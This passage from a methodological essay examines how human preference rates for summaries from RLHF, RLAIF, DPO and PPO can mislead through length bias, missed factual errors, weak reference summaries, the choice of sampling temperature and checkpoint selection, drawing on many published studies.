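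Matching summaries by length quickly shrinks the dataset. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of language models judging summaries, kept only texts whose human-written summary had 95 to 105 words and told the models to write 100-word summaries. This left 286 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and 276 from a second dataset. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 286 independent comparisons are enough to detect a true preference rate of about 58%, but not one of 55%.

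Telling the models how much to write is less wasteful than discarding pairs, but limiting the number of sentences doesn't control the number of words. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3 with two other summarisers on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. They asked GPT-3 for three sentences on CNN articles and one on BBC articles, and it produced the requested number 98% of the time. But its sentences were longer than those of the other systems, averaging 23 words on CNN articles against 15 or 16. Its CNN summaries were about 9 words longer than those of BRIO, the next best system.

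Raters still seemed to care little about this difference in length. Three people judged the summaries of each article, and the majority favoured GPT-3's on 58% of CNN articles and BRIO's on 36%. The correlation between GPT-3's extra length and its extra votes was 0.17 on CNN articles and 0.02 on BBC ones. Goyal and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain such a large preference, which seems right.

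But the length effect may matter even though the correlation is low. The correlation measures how closely votes follow length from one article to the next, not how many votes GPT-3 would have lost at equal length, and with three votes per article, much of the variation is noise. In the TL;DR data, raters' preference for the longer of two summaries from one policy was also weak, yet correcting for length removed about a quarter of the larger RLHF model's lead. Goyal and colleagues' raters ranked the third system, T0, worst on 67% of CNN articles, and the shortness of its summaries was among the most common reasons they gave.

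Lee and colleagues consider their correction imperfect and suggest adding a term to the training objective that encourages all policies to write summaries of similar length. Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggest this may be difficult. Penalising length during PPO often stopped the reward from rising at all. In the dialogue setting, where training did work, the penalty cut the average output from 94 tokens to 72, but the resulting policy won only 44% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO. The simulated judges' preference for longer responses could partly explain that result.

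A maximum length is not enough either, because the TL;DR policies had one and their summaries ended up just below it. When comparing alignment methods, the cleanest design is probably to give every method the same target word count and check that the average lengths match. Raters can then answer the ordinary preference question, and the result doesn't depend on a fitted curve. The result holds only for that target, though. A method that wins at 25 words may lose at 50, so the comparison is worth running at more than one length.

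## Factual errors that an overall preference can miss

Two summaries of equal length can differ in accuracy. Lee and colleagues show three summaries of a post by someone who bought a used computer for 5,000 kr and a separate monitor for about 2,000 kr. The SFT summary leaves out the prices. The RLAIF summary gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr, which is roughly what both items cost together. Lee and colleagues put this incorrect figure in bold as one of the salient details missing from the SFT summary.

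The mistake is easy to miss because nothing in the sentence looks wrong. A rater can tell that a summary is fluent by reading it once, and can usually tell from memory of the post whether it covers the main points. To find a false detail, the rater has to check each claim against the post. Even a rater who finds the mistake gives only one overall preference, so the summary's other strengths can outweigh it. This may have happened with the four raters who chose the broader but inaccurate summary of the wedding post.

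A rough model shows how little of a difference in accuracy may reach the preference rate. Suppose a share $a$ of method A's summaries contain an invented detail, a share $b$ of method B's do, and the two are otherwise equally good. A rater notices an invented detail with probability $d$. If the rater notices one in only one of the two summaries, it settles the choice with probability $w$, and otherwise the rater is equally likely to pick either. B's preference rate is then

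$$0.5 + \frac{d\,w\,(a-b)}{2}.$$

If model A invents something in 20% of its summaries and model B in 10%, raters who penalise every invention will prefer B 55% of the time. If raters notice only 30% of inventions, and half of those decide their choice, B's rate falls to 50.75%, and a team would need about 35,000 comparisons to detect the difference. A's advantage from writing longer summaries could easily be bigger than that. The length effect that Stiennon and colleagues estimated for their RLHF models, about 5 points, would cancel B's lead even if raters penalised every invention.

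### How many errors raters notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides evidence on both $d$ and $w$, although its data are overall scores on several tasks, not side-by-side choices on summaries alone. The 900 outputs studied were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowd workers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked each output for ten kinds of error, including factual errors (claims that are false whatever the request said) and inconsistency (claims that misrepresent the material in the request), which is the most important failure in a summary.

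The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to estimate how far each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error had a weight of zero, but each occurred in under 1% of outputs, so the result is weak evidence of how much people mind them. Rarity doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors, because workers marked them in about 6% of outputs and refusals in about 2%.

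The low weight could mean that people noticed factual errors and didn't care much, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate the two, since the people giving scores were not the people marking errors. A second experiment suggests that not noticing is a large part of it. The researchers generated 1,500 new outputs, using hidden instructions to make some cautious and others assertive, and checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of outputs with an error, leaving out refusals:

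| Style of output | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers for both kinds of error. They found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most.

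The crowd figures use the majority judgement of four workers per output, which hides errors that only one of them saw. If workers noticed errors independently and never raised a false alarm, an individual would have caught about 55% of the factual errors in cautious outputs, 30% in ordinary ones and 18% in assertive ones. These workers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so someone who only has to say which summary is better probably catches fewer.

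The researchers checked 300 outputs for each kind of error, or about 60 per style (there were also simple and complex styles), so each of their rates has a standard error of around 5 percentage points. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The gaps between the crowd and the researchers on ordinary and assertive outputs are too large to be chance, though the researchers admit they were not strictly unbiased judges. Trained raters reading a short Reddit post should also do better than crowd workers checking facts about the world.

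Wording can change which method looks more accurate, so its effect is more worrying than errors that raters miss equally often for both methods. In the same experiment, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, but a method that makes a model sound more confident could also win comparisons while making the model's errors harder to spot.

### Near-ties on TL;DR

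*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest direct test on TL;DR summaries. It compares ordinary DPO, trained on the human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, with a variant called MPO, which needs no human labels because it trains on pairs of summaries that the model writes itself. The "chosen" summary comes from beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, and the "rejected" one from random sampling, which strays from the source more often.

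Ten students each read ten posts, with a DPO summary and an MPO summary of each. They said which summary better covered the most important points, then which had a consistency problem. They preferred MPO's summary on coverage in 51 of the 100 comparisons. They found a consistency problem only in DPO's summary for 36 posts, only in MPO's for 29, in both for 25 and in neither for 10.

Choi and colleagues conclude that DPO was significantly worse on consistency despite the similar win rates, but their data are too weak to show that the preference rate hid a difference in factual errors. They report no significance test, and if the two methods were equally prone to problems, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 29 would occur about 46% of the time. Only one person judged each post. If the true split is 36 to 29, detecting it reliably would take around 1,200 posts.

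The way the researchers chose the posts is a bigger problem. They used AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency that runs from 0 to 1, to pick 50 posts where only MPO's summary scored above 0.5 and 50 where only DPO's did. Students preferred the higher-scoring summary on 35 of the first 50 posts and 34 of the other 50, so they preferred MPO's summary on 51% of posts overall. Because the two groups are the same size, the overall result has to be close to 50% whenever students follow the score about equally often in both, even if one method is much better on TL;DR as a whole. The 51% therefore can't show that the methods are equally good.

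The study shows that overall choices can respond to factual consistency. Students chose the summary with the higher AlignScore on 69 of the 100 posts. But the researchers had picked posts where the scores fell on opposite sides of a threshold, and had told students to focus on numbers, facts and dates that do not appear in the source. Raters without that reminder might have chosen the higher-scoring summary less often.

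The paper's automatic results are a better sign that preference and consistency can diverge. When both methods used beam search, MPO's AlignScore averaged 91.6 out of 100 over the test set, compared with 88.1 for DPO. Yet GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries in 52.7% of the 5,332 cases where the two differed, a small lead but well outside the margin of error. However, an old language model is a poor substitute for a person, and there may have been good reasons to prefer DPO. Copying can also raise a summary's AlignScore. When Choi and colleagues repeated MPO training for several rounds, consistency improved as the summaries copied more text from the post, and one third-round summary opened with the post's title word for word.

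Human raters preferred RLHF and RLAIF summaries each 50% of the time, but Lee and colleagues noticed differences when they read the summaries. RLHF sometimes invented plausible details where RLAIF did not. One RLHF summary gave the poster's age as 20, which the post neither mentions nor implies. RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences.

RLAIF invented things too, so its accuracy did not necessarily offset RLHF's fluency. Several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", which the poster had not asked, and the 7,000 kr computer also came from RLAIF. The ranking of 70 pairs by criterion found no significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out. If RLHF invented something in 20% of summaries and RLAIF in 10%, even raters who caught every invention would rank RLAIF as more accurate in only 55% of forced choices, well below the roughly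 67% that 70 pairs can reliably detect.

Both studies show how easily an evaluation of the usual size could miss a difference in accuracy between two methods with equal preference rates, but neither establishes that two such methods differed.

### Training for factual consistency

If raters' choices only weakly penalise errors, one alternative is to train against errors directly. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward was the log-probability that the article entails the summary, combined with the usual penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

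They worked mainly with XSum, a dataset of BBC articles where the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest of the article is the source. That sentence often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model trained to imitate it learns to add unsupported details. Three raters answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary of 100 articles, with instructions to answer no for any slight flaw. The table gives the share of yes answers:

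| Summaries | Understandable | Supported by the article | Captures the main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 99.3% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Supervised model | 99.0% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 98.0% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty | 98.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

Raters found nearly all of the supervised model's summaries easy to understand, but they also found unsupported content in nearly three quarters of them, so a summary's readability did not show whether it was true.

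The entailment reward doubled the share of fully supported summaries and also raised the scores for main idea and conciseness. One reason is that the model learned to leave things out. Average length fell from about 22 tokens to 18 with the weaker penalty. For the version with the stronger penalty, the researchers examined 60 summaries at the point in training where the classifier's label changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one.

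The scores may also have risen together because the questions overlap. A summary with an invented detail can lose its conciseness mark as well, because that detail is rarely one of the "necessary details". Raters who have caught a mistake may also become stricter about everything else.

Roit and colleagues didn't ask raters which summary they preferred overall, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement a preference rate would have shown. Raters who like longer summaries could even have rated these summaries lower. None of the four questions was about how much of the article a summary covered.

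The classifier missed errors too. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the version with the weaker penalty, while raters accepted 56.6%. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had small additions such as names, numbers, places or job titles. In one, the model called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. A model trained on any reward still needs to be checked by other means.

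The effect of ordinary preference training on factual consistency is less clear. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave their RLHF models higher accuracy scores than the SFT models. Roit and colleagues' classifier found almost no difference on TL;DR summaries. It classified 94.6% of those from the larger of these RLHF models as factually consistent, compared with 94.1% from Roit and colleagues' own supervised model. Choi and colleagues found that training a model with PPO on human preferences lowered its average AlignScore from 89.2 after SFT to 83.1. The studies used different models and measures, and RLHF summaries tend to be longer, which gives them more chances to contain an error. Even so, a team can't assume that a method with a high preference rate has also reduced factual errors.

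### Asking about each criterion separately

Asking raters about accuracy in a separate question addresses $w$ in the model above, because they no longer have to weigh an error against good coverage. It does not by itself improve $d$, the chance that a rater notices the error.

Asking about specific qualities can reveal much that an overall preference hides. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had four people compare GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, written in two ways. Hierarchical merging summarises each part of the book and then merges the summaries. Incremental updating keeps one running summary and revises it after each part. Overall, people preferred hierarchical merging by 54% to 44%, which is within the range of chance for 100 pairs. But they preferred incremental updating by 83% to 11% for its level of detail, and hierarchical merging by 59% to 35% for its structure.

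Raters can see a summary's detail and structure in the text itself, but not its accuracy, and their general impression can influence their answers about accuracy. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing workers some outputs that the same model had written for a different request. As expected, workers scored these badly for relevance and for consistency with the request. They also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request. They had probably decided that the response was bad and then found fault with everything about it.

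Workers who had just checked an output for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores from people who hadn't. Asking about facts before overall preference may therefore be an easy way to make the preference reflect accuracy. But it also changes what the preference rate measures, since ordinary readers don't fill in a checklist before deciding which summary they like.

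Raters do not necessarily agree more about facts than about overall preferences. In Roit and colleagues' study, all three raters gave the same answer for 60% of summaries when asked whether the source text supported the summary. Because the question was yes-or-no, two raters agreed about 73% of the time on average, the same rate that Stiennon and colleagues found for overall preferences.

Marking the exact location of an error is harder still. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied hotel highlights, short selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. They recruited 124 crowd workers to read 496 highlights and mark any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Although the team ran three pilot studies, screened workers by their approval ratings and offered a bonus for careful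 work, only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which was a highlight about views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

When experts from the hotel-search company trivago examined 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a claim as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search. Hosking and colleagues' workers mostly missed errors, whereas these workers also reported many that didn't exist. The language models the team tried were not reliable either. GPT-4o marked far too much, and o3-mini marked very little, though its marks were accurate.

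Asking a simpler question seems to help. An earlier study of hotel highlights asked only whether each highlight contained an invention, a contradiction, both or neither. About two thirds of the answers came from workers who had passed the attention check, although that task had one check instead of two.

Even when the marked errors are real, counting them doesn't show how serious they are, so a team should also record the severity of each one. Of the 28 real errors in their sample, the experts judged 13 unlikely to cause complaints and 13 likely to cause complaints without a request for compensation. Only two were serious enough to risk compensation claims or damage to the company's reputation.

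For TL;DR, where the sources are short, the most practical approach is probably to have a few trained people check each summary by itself, and to report the error rate next to the preference rate. This also needs fewer posts if the checkers are careful. To tell a 20% error rate from a 10% one with 80% power, careful checkers need about 200 posts with a summary from each method. A forced choice between the two summaries on accuracy needs about 780, because in three quarters of the pairs either both summaries have an error or neither does, and the rater has to guess. But checkers who catch only 30% of the errors need about 750 posts.

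Checking summaries against their sources is impractical when the sources are very long. The books in Chang and colleagues' study averaged 190,000 tokens, roughly 140,000 words or ten hours of reading. Their annotators earned $15 per summary for about half an hour's work, marking passages that confused them without consulting the book. At that rate, having one person read each of the 100 books would cost around $30,000 before anyone checked a claim. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy for this reason, but they did find errors in the summaries of one novel. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as a character's mother, while GPT-4 gave his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. A rater who hadn't read the novel could notice GPT-4's mistake because the summary contradicts itself, but would have no reason to doubt Claude 2's claim.

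## How the result depends on the summary's purpose and the source text

A rater who catches every error in two summaries still has to decide which facts were worth including, and that depends on who will read the summary and why. In the wedding-planning example, someone skimming the forum for posts to answer will open the post before replying, so summary A's invented doubt about trying on dresses does them little harm, and its mention of the bridal party helps them choose. Someone who replies from the summary alone is probably better off with B, because A may lead them to advise the writer on a question she never asked.

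Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, argued that a general-purpose summary is an illusion. A summary can stand in for its source, preview it, refresh the memory of someone who has read it, or prompt someone to read it, and no single text does all of these well. She concluded that nobody can evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for. In her example of a service that summarises book reviews for librarians, the real test is whether librarians buy the same books after reading the summaries as they would after reading the full reviews. She admitted that this could take a large study, partly because prices also affect what librarians buy. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) found that purpose still received little attention in summarisation research.

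In their TL;DR evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues partly specified a purpose by judging how well summaries serve someone who can't read the post. The evaluation didn't specify who that person is or what they want to do with the information.

### Changing the question

*How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* tests how much the question matters. The researchers had three models, FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4, summarise 100 articles from each of three news collections: CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and Newsroom. They hired seven professional proofreaders, three each for CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom and one for XSum. The proofreaders ranked the three summaries of each article in answer to four questions. These are the resulting preference rates on CNN/Daily Mail:

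| Question | StableLM over FlanT5 | StableLM over GPT-4 | FlanT5 over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer overall? | 54% | 21% | 21% |
| Which would you prefer if you were monitoring the news for important world events? | 47% | 20% | 27% |
| Which best captures the main details of the event? | 76% | 69% | 27% |
| Which has the fewest unnecessary details? | 42% | 5% | 30% |

The paper's text gives 76% as StableLM's rate over GPT-4 on main details, but the chart gives 69%. The chart is probably right, because the other rates in the text match it and 76% is the figure for StableLM over FlanT5 on the same question.

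Either way, StableLM loses heavily to GPT-4 overall but wins clearly on main details. The change from 21% to 69% on 100 articles is nearly eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The paper also counts StableLM's fall from 54% to 47% against FlanT5 as a reversal, but this could easily be noise. With 100 articles, the 95% interval around 54% runs from about 44% to 64%, so there was no clear preference to reverse.

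Of the four questions, only the one about world events mentions a use for the summary, and it changed none of the three rates by more than 7 points. Questions about a particular quality of the summary caused the large changes. The study is therefore good evidence that rankings depend on which quality raters are thinking about, but weak evidence that they depend on the summary's purpose.

Another problem with the main-details result is that raters ranked the summaries before they saw the article. Screenshots in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* show that the rating website put the article on the page after the ranking. Raters could compare what the three summaries mentioned, but they couldn't know what all three had left out. A summary with many details would do well on the main-details question and badly on the one about unnecessary details, as StableLM did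 against GPT-4.

The paper's other main finding is that 50 articles are enough to show which of two models people prefer. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 50 from the 100 articles and report that the same model came out ahead every time. This is believable for GPT-4's 79% wins, but it can't be right for StableLM's 54% against FlanT5, because at that rate roughly one random set in five would put FlanT5 ahead. The chart also shows StableLM averaging 72% across the sets of 50. Random sets from the same votes should average close to 54%, so at least one of the plotted figures is probably wrong.

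Even without that error, resampling would show only how well 50 articles reproduce the result for these 100. The sets of 50 overlap heavily, so their results vary less than those from fresh samples would, and the 100 articles could be unrepresentative. By the usual formula, 50 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of about 70%. That is enough to separate GPT-4 from a much weaker model, but most comparisons between alignment methods are closer.

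Preferences also varied with the source text. GPT-4 beat both rivals 79% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, but beat the closer rival only 58% of the time on Newsroom. Different proofreaders judged the two collections, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

### Telling raters and models who is reading

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) more directly tested the effect of naming a reader, using general chatbot requests instead of summaries. They attached invented details to each request. For example, the person asking "Is coffee good for you?" might have high blood pressure. Raters compared three pairs of models on 100 requests per pair in each of three conditions, with the details given to nobody, to the raters only, or to both the raters and the models.

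When neither the raters nor the models saw the details, raters favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. Showing the details only to the raters barely changed the result, at 51% to 41%. When the models saw them too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Gemma and Jamba followed the same pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed ahead of Llama throughout. Each reversal only just reaches significance on a simple test.

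For human raters, knowing who the answer was for changed the winner only when the models could write a different answer for that reader. If the same is true of summaries, a team comparing methods for nurses should tell the models that they are writing for nurses, because telling only the raters may not be enough.

In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had readers judge summaries that answered their own questions. They recruited 20 volunteers through professional networks, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates. Each volunteer described their expertise and what they needed information for, then submitted up to eight questions from their own work. For each question, the system retrieved ten abstracts of research papers, and two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, each summarised them twice, once with the volunteer's profile and once without. The volunteer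 then compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament, with two first-round pairs and a final, and could answer "neither" when both summaries in a pair were inadequate. The 140 questions produced 420 comparisons.

Personalised summaries won 58.5% of the 248 decided comparisons with a generic one. The paper gives more prominence to their 63% win rate in the final round, but that figure includes finals between two personalised summaries. A regression that separates the effects of model and profile estimates that DeepSeek's personalised summaries would beat its own generic ones about 65% of the time (interval 50% to 77%). The choice of model mattered more than personalisation, with DeepSeek beating Llama in 73% of their first-round comparisons.

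The design can't quite show that different readers need different summaries, because only the person who asked a question judged its summaries. A personalised summary may have won because it suited that reader, or because the profile led the model to write something more specific that anyone would have liked. Having a nurse and a materials scientist judge each other's summaries would help to separate these explanations. Cachola and colleagues chose not to measure agreement between raters because they expected people with different backgrounds to disagree, which is plausible but is also the claim that most needs evidence.

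### Reference summaries written for someone else

A mismatch between readers can also distort a preference rate without anyone noticing. For example, when Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article an average of 6.23.

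Length explains part of this result, since the three opening sentences were about 50% longer than the references. A linear correction to equal length lowers their score to 5.68, still slightly above the references. The researchers worried that raters were making a mistake, so they checked individual judgements. Raters had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference in 20 of 143 cases, and at least 3 points lower in 7. Of those 20 references, 13 left out one of the article's key points and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable.

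The likely cause is that the references began as bullet-point "highlights" on the news sites. Their writers often assumed that the reader had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A highlight that omits information in the headline works well on the website but not for a rater who sees only the article.

A preference rate against reference summaries depends on the quality of the references and the audience they were written for. A rate of 50% means only parity with those references. On CNN/Daily Mail, a model could beat the references and still do worse than a program that copies the article's first three sentences. The TL;DR references are also weak, since raters gave only 23% of them the top overall score, compared with 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries. If one model scores 65% against one dataset's references and another scores 55% against a different dataset's,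 the rates are therefore weak evidence of which model is better. Flawed references are another reason to have raters compare the models' outputs directly.

### Current models against better references

A large recent study shows how much the source and the references can change the picture. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used five datasets:

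| Source | Reference summary | Samples that people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 300 |
| Research papers | News articles for a general audience | 300 |
| Several news articles on one event | One combined summary | 200 |
| Videos of academic talks | The paper's abstract | 300 |
| EU legal texts in 24 languages | Official summaries | 720 |

Three raters judged each of the 1,820 samples. They saw the source and six unlabelled summaries, scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six overall. The human summaries beat each model between 66% and 90% of the time. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence. The order of the five models changed between datasets, so a reader who saw only one of the win-rate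 matrices could pick the wrong model for a different kind of document.

On TL;DR, by contrast, raters preferred even a small RLHF model from 2020 to the human summaries. Models have improved greatly since then, so the reversal must come from the task, the references or the raters. An editor's synopsis of a novel is much harder to beat than a line a Reddit user typed at the end of a post. Raters' usual preference for longer summaries doesn't explain the human lead, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries.

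The raters may explain some of it. Liu and colleagues admitted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores closely followed the experts', and later excluded raters who drifted too far from the others. Raters also scored informativeness and faithfulness alongside the overall ranking, which may have led them to weigh those qualities more heavily than an ordinary reader would. These are sensible ways to get careful judgements, but they mean the 66% to 90% result applies to trained judges using a rubric.

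The researchers also checked whether the models had an unfair advantage from seeing the published references in training. They paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI, 24 for each dataset. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, though only by 0.03 to 0.09 points. With so few summaries, the growth on any one dataset could be chance, but the results don't suggest that the original references made human writers look better than they are.

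The study also suggests that a summary need not be limited to what its source contains. When automatic fact-checkers could consult only the research paper, they scored the human-written science news below summaries from all five models. The human summaries' scores recovered once the checkers could also search the web, because journalists had added true background that lay readers need. Raters counted the extra facts in the CNN/Daily Mail references as a flaw because they wanted a faithful stand-in for the article, but an explanation for the public may be worse without such facts.

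### From Reddit posts to other documents

A method's win on TL;DR might carry over to another kind of document in two ways. The trained policy might summarise the new documents well, or the same method might win again if a team retrained everything on them. Most of the evidence is about the first possibility.

Stiennon and colleagues' news test is the most direct. TL;DR references are about half as long as those for CNN/Daily Mail and three times as abstractive, meaning that they reuse much less of the source's wording, according to *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020). The raters also had slightly different instructions for news, with less weight on fluency and on matching the source's intent. These are the overall scores, using the 6.7-billion-parameter version of each model except T5, which is larger:

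| Summaries of news articles | Average length (characters) | Overall score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| No fine-tuning | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |

The RLHF model still outscored the SFT model after the move from Reddit to news, by 5.25 to 4.41. It had comfortably beaten the reference summaries on TL;DR, but on news it scored below them, despite the references' flaws. The ranking by score matches the ranking by length exactly, so it's hard to say how much of any gap is due to quality, although T5 and the references differ by 0.38 points at almost the same length.

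The raters' preferences also seem to carry over from Reddit posts to news articles. The larger reward model was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, yet it matched raters' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another (66.9%). This suggests that TL;DR preferences may reflect something general about good summaries. But the raters for both tasks came from the same trained pool, so the result doesn't show that other readers share their standards.

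There's more reason for doubt with long documents. A TL;DR post takes a minute or two to read, so the models hardly have to choose between distant parts of the text. When Liu and colleagues split the research papers by length, with language models as the judges, human-written summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest third and 0.54 on the longest. Methods that look equal on TL;DR's Reddit posts could differ a lot in how well they summarise a 50-page report.

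Medical text is where there is least reason to assume that a result from other kinds of text will hold. A researcher reading about a vaccine may want the methods and statistics, while a family doctor needs the clinical implications and contraindications, so a team has to choose a reader before it can write the evaluation question. Invented details, which overall preferences may barely penalise, are also more dangerous in a clinical summary. Liu and colleagues included neither clinical notes nor social media posts, and none of the studies here ran the same alignment methods on both.

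A large win on TL;DR, such as RLHF's over SFT, is reasonable evidence about which method to try first on other short texts, but the size of the win probably won't transfer. Close results, such as the tie between RLAIF and RLHF, are less useful, because a hospital and a news site could have good reasons to choose different methods. A team with a particular use in mind would learn more from about 200 comparisons on its own documents, judged by some of the people who will read the summaries. That is enough comparisons to detect a true win rate of 60%.

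## What a preference rate shows about an alignment method

Comparisons on a team's own documents can show which of two finished models its readers prefer. Researchers who publish on alignment usually want to show something broader, that one training method is better than another. But raters compare summaries from individual models, and a model's win rate can also depend on its training data, its training settings and how researchers sampled the summaries.

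A sound evaluation is enough to show that people preferred a model's summaries. Showing that the model's training method is better also requires everything except the method to be equal, or close enough not to matter. The best-known TL;DR comparisons fall short of that in several ways.

### Data and labelling effort

The clearest example of an unequal comparison is the one Stiennon and colleagues made between their RLHF models and their SFT baseline. The RLHF models were trained using thousands of hours of raters' work, but the baseline was not trained on example summaries that took a comparable amount of work to produce.

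*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives some idea of how much an SFT model can gain from better examples. People preferred the output of a model fine-tuned on first-draft summaries to human-written summaries 44% of the time. Fine-tuning on drafts improved using only 100 pieces of human feedback raised this to 51%. When the two models were compared directly, people preferred the second 57% of the time. Each rate has a margin of 5 points, which matches one standard error from 100 comparisons, so the improvement could be due to chance.

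A cheaper control gives SFT the same comparisons that the other methods use. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the summaries that raters had chosen, and it did not improve significantly on ordinary SFT when GPT-4 was the judge. Training on summaries people liked therefore doesn't by itself explain DPO's advantage. But a chosen summary is only the better of two and may still be mediocre, so the control doesn't show what SFT could do if skilled writers spent those thousands of hours on examples.

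DPO learns only from the labelled pairs, while PPO also generates summaries for Reddit posts that have no comparisons. This extra data should favour PPO, so it can't explain DPO's higher win rate.

### Sampling temperature

At temperature 0, a model chooses words without randomness, whereas at temperature 1 it draws each token in proportion to its probability. Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from a PPO policy at these two temperatures. Although the same trained model wrote both sets of summaries, those sampled at temperature 1 won only 17% of the time.

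That effect is much bigger than the difference between methods in the same study, where DPO at temperature 0.25 beat PPO at temperature 0 in 58% of human judgements. Most pairs had two raters, who agreed 65% of the time. Allowing for this, the 272 judgements give an interval of about 51% to 65%.

The study also had people compare PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, with the SFT model at temperature 0.25. They preferred PPO 57% of the time, which is within the range of chance for 122 judgements. Had the researchers sampled PPO only at temperature 1, they would probably have concluded that RLHF made the model worse. The RLHF policy of Lee and colleagues won 73% of the time against its own SFT baseline. The models and raters were different, but the gap between the two win rates raises the possibility that DPO was compared with a weak example of PPO.

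Comparing two methods at the same temperature can favour whichever one happens to suit that temperature. Rafailov and colleagues used the best temperature for each, which is closer to how someone would deploy the models. When they tested the two policies on news articles, again with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO did better than PPO at both temperatures. DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25, against 26% and 23% for PPO.

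### Checkpoints and cleaning

Researchers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training and must choose which one to test. For each RL policy, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints that had earned high rewards. They asked a language model how often each checkpoint's summaries beat the SFT model's, read about a dozen examples themselves, and picked the checkpoint that did best on both.

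The final human evaluation used posts that played no part in this selection. But it still gave the RL policies four chances, whereas the researchers describe no such selection for the SFT model, which they trained for a single pass through the data. If the checkpoints' true win rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, picking the best of four would gain about 3 points over picking one at random.

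The RLHF and RLAIF policies were selected in the same way, which makes the comparison between them fairer. However, a language model helped choose both policies, which may have favoured an RLHF policy that a language model would rate highly and made the two methods look more alike than they are.

Raters saw slightly edited versions of the summaries the policies had written. The RLHF and RLAIF policies often added stray full stops or spaces at the end, possibly because the reward model had scored such endings highly. Lee and colleagues automatically removed certain symbols so that raters could concentrate on the content. This makes sense for comparing content, but it means the reported rates leave out a fault that training introduced. Running the same script on every model's output, and counting how often it changes something, would keep the comparison fair without hiding the fault.

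### Settings and luck

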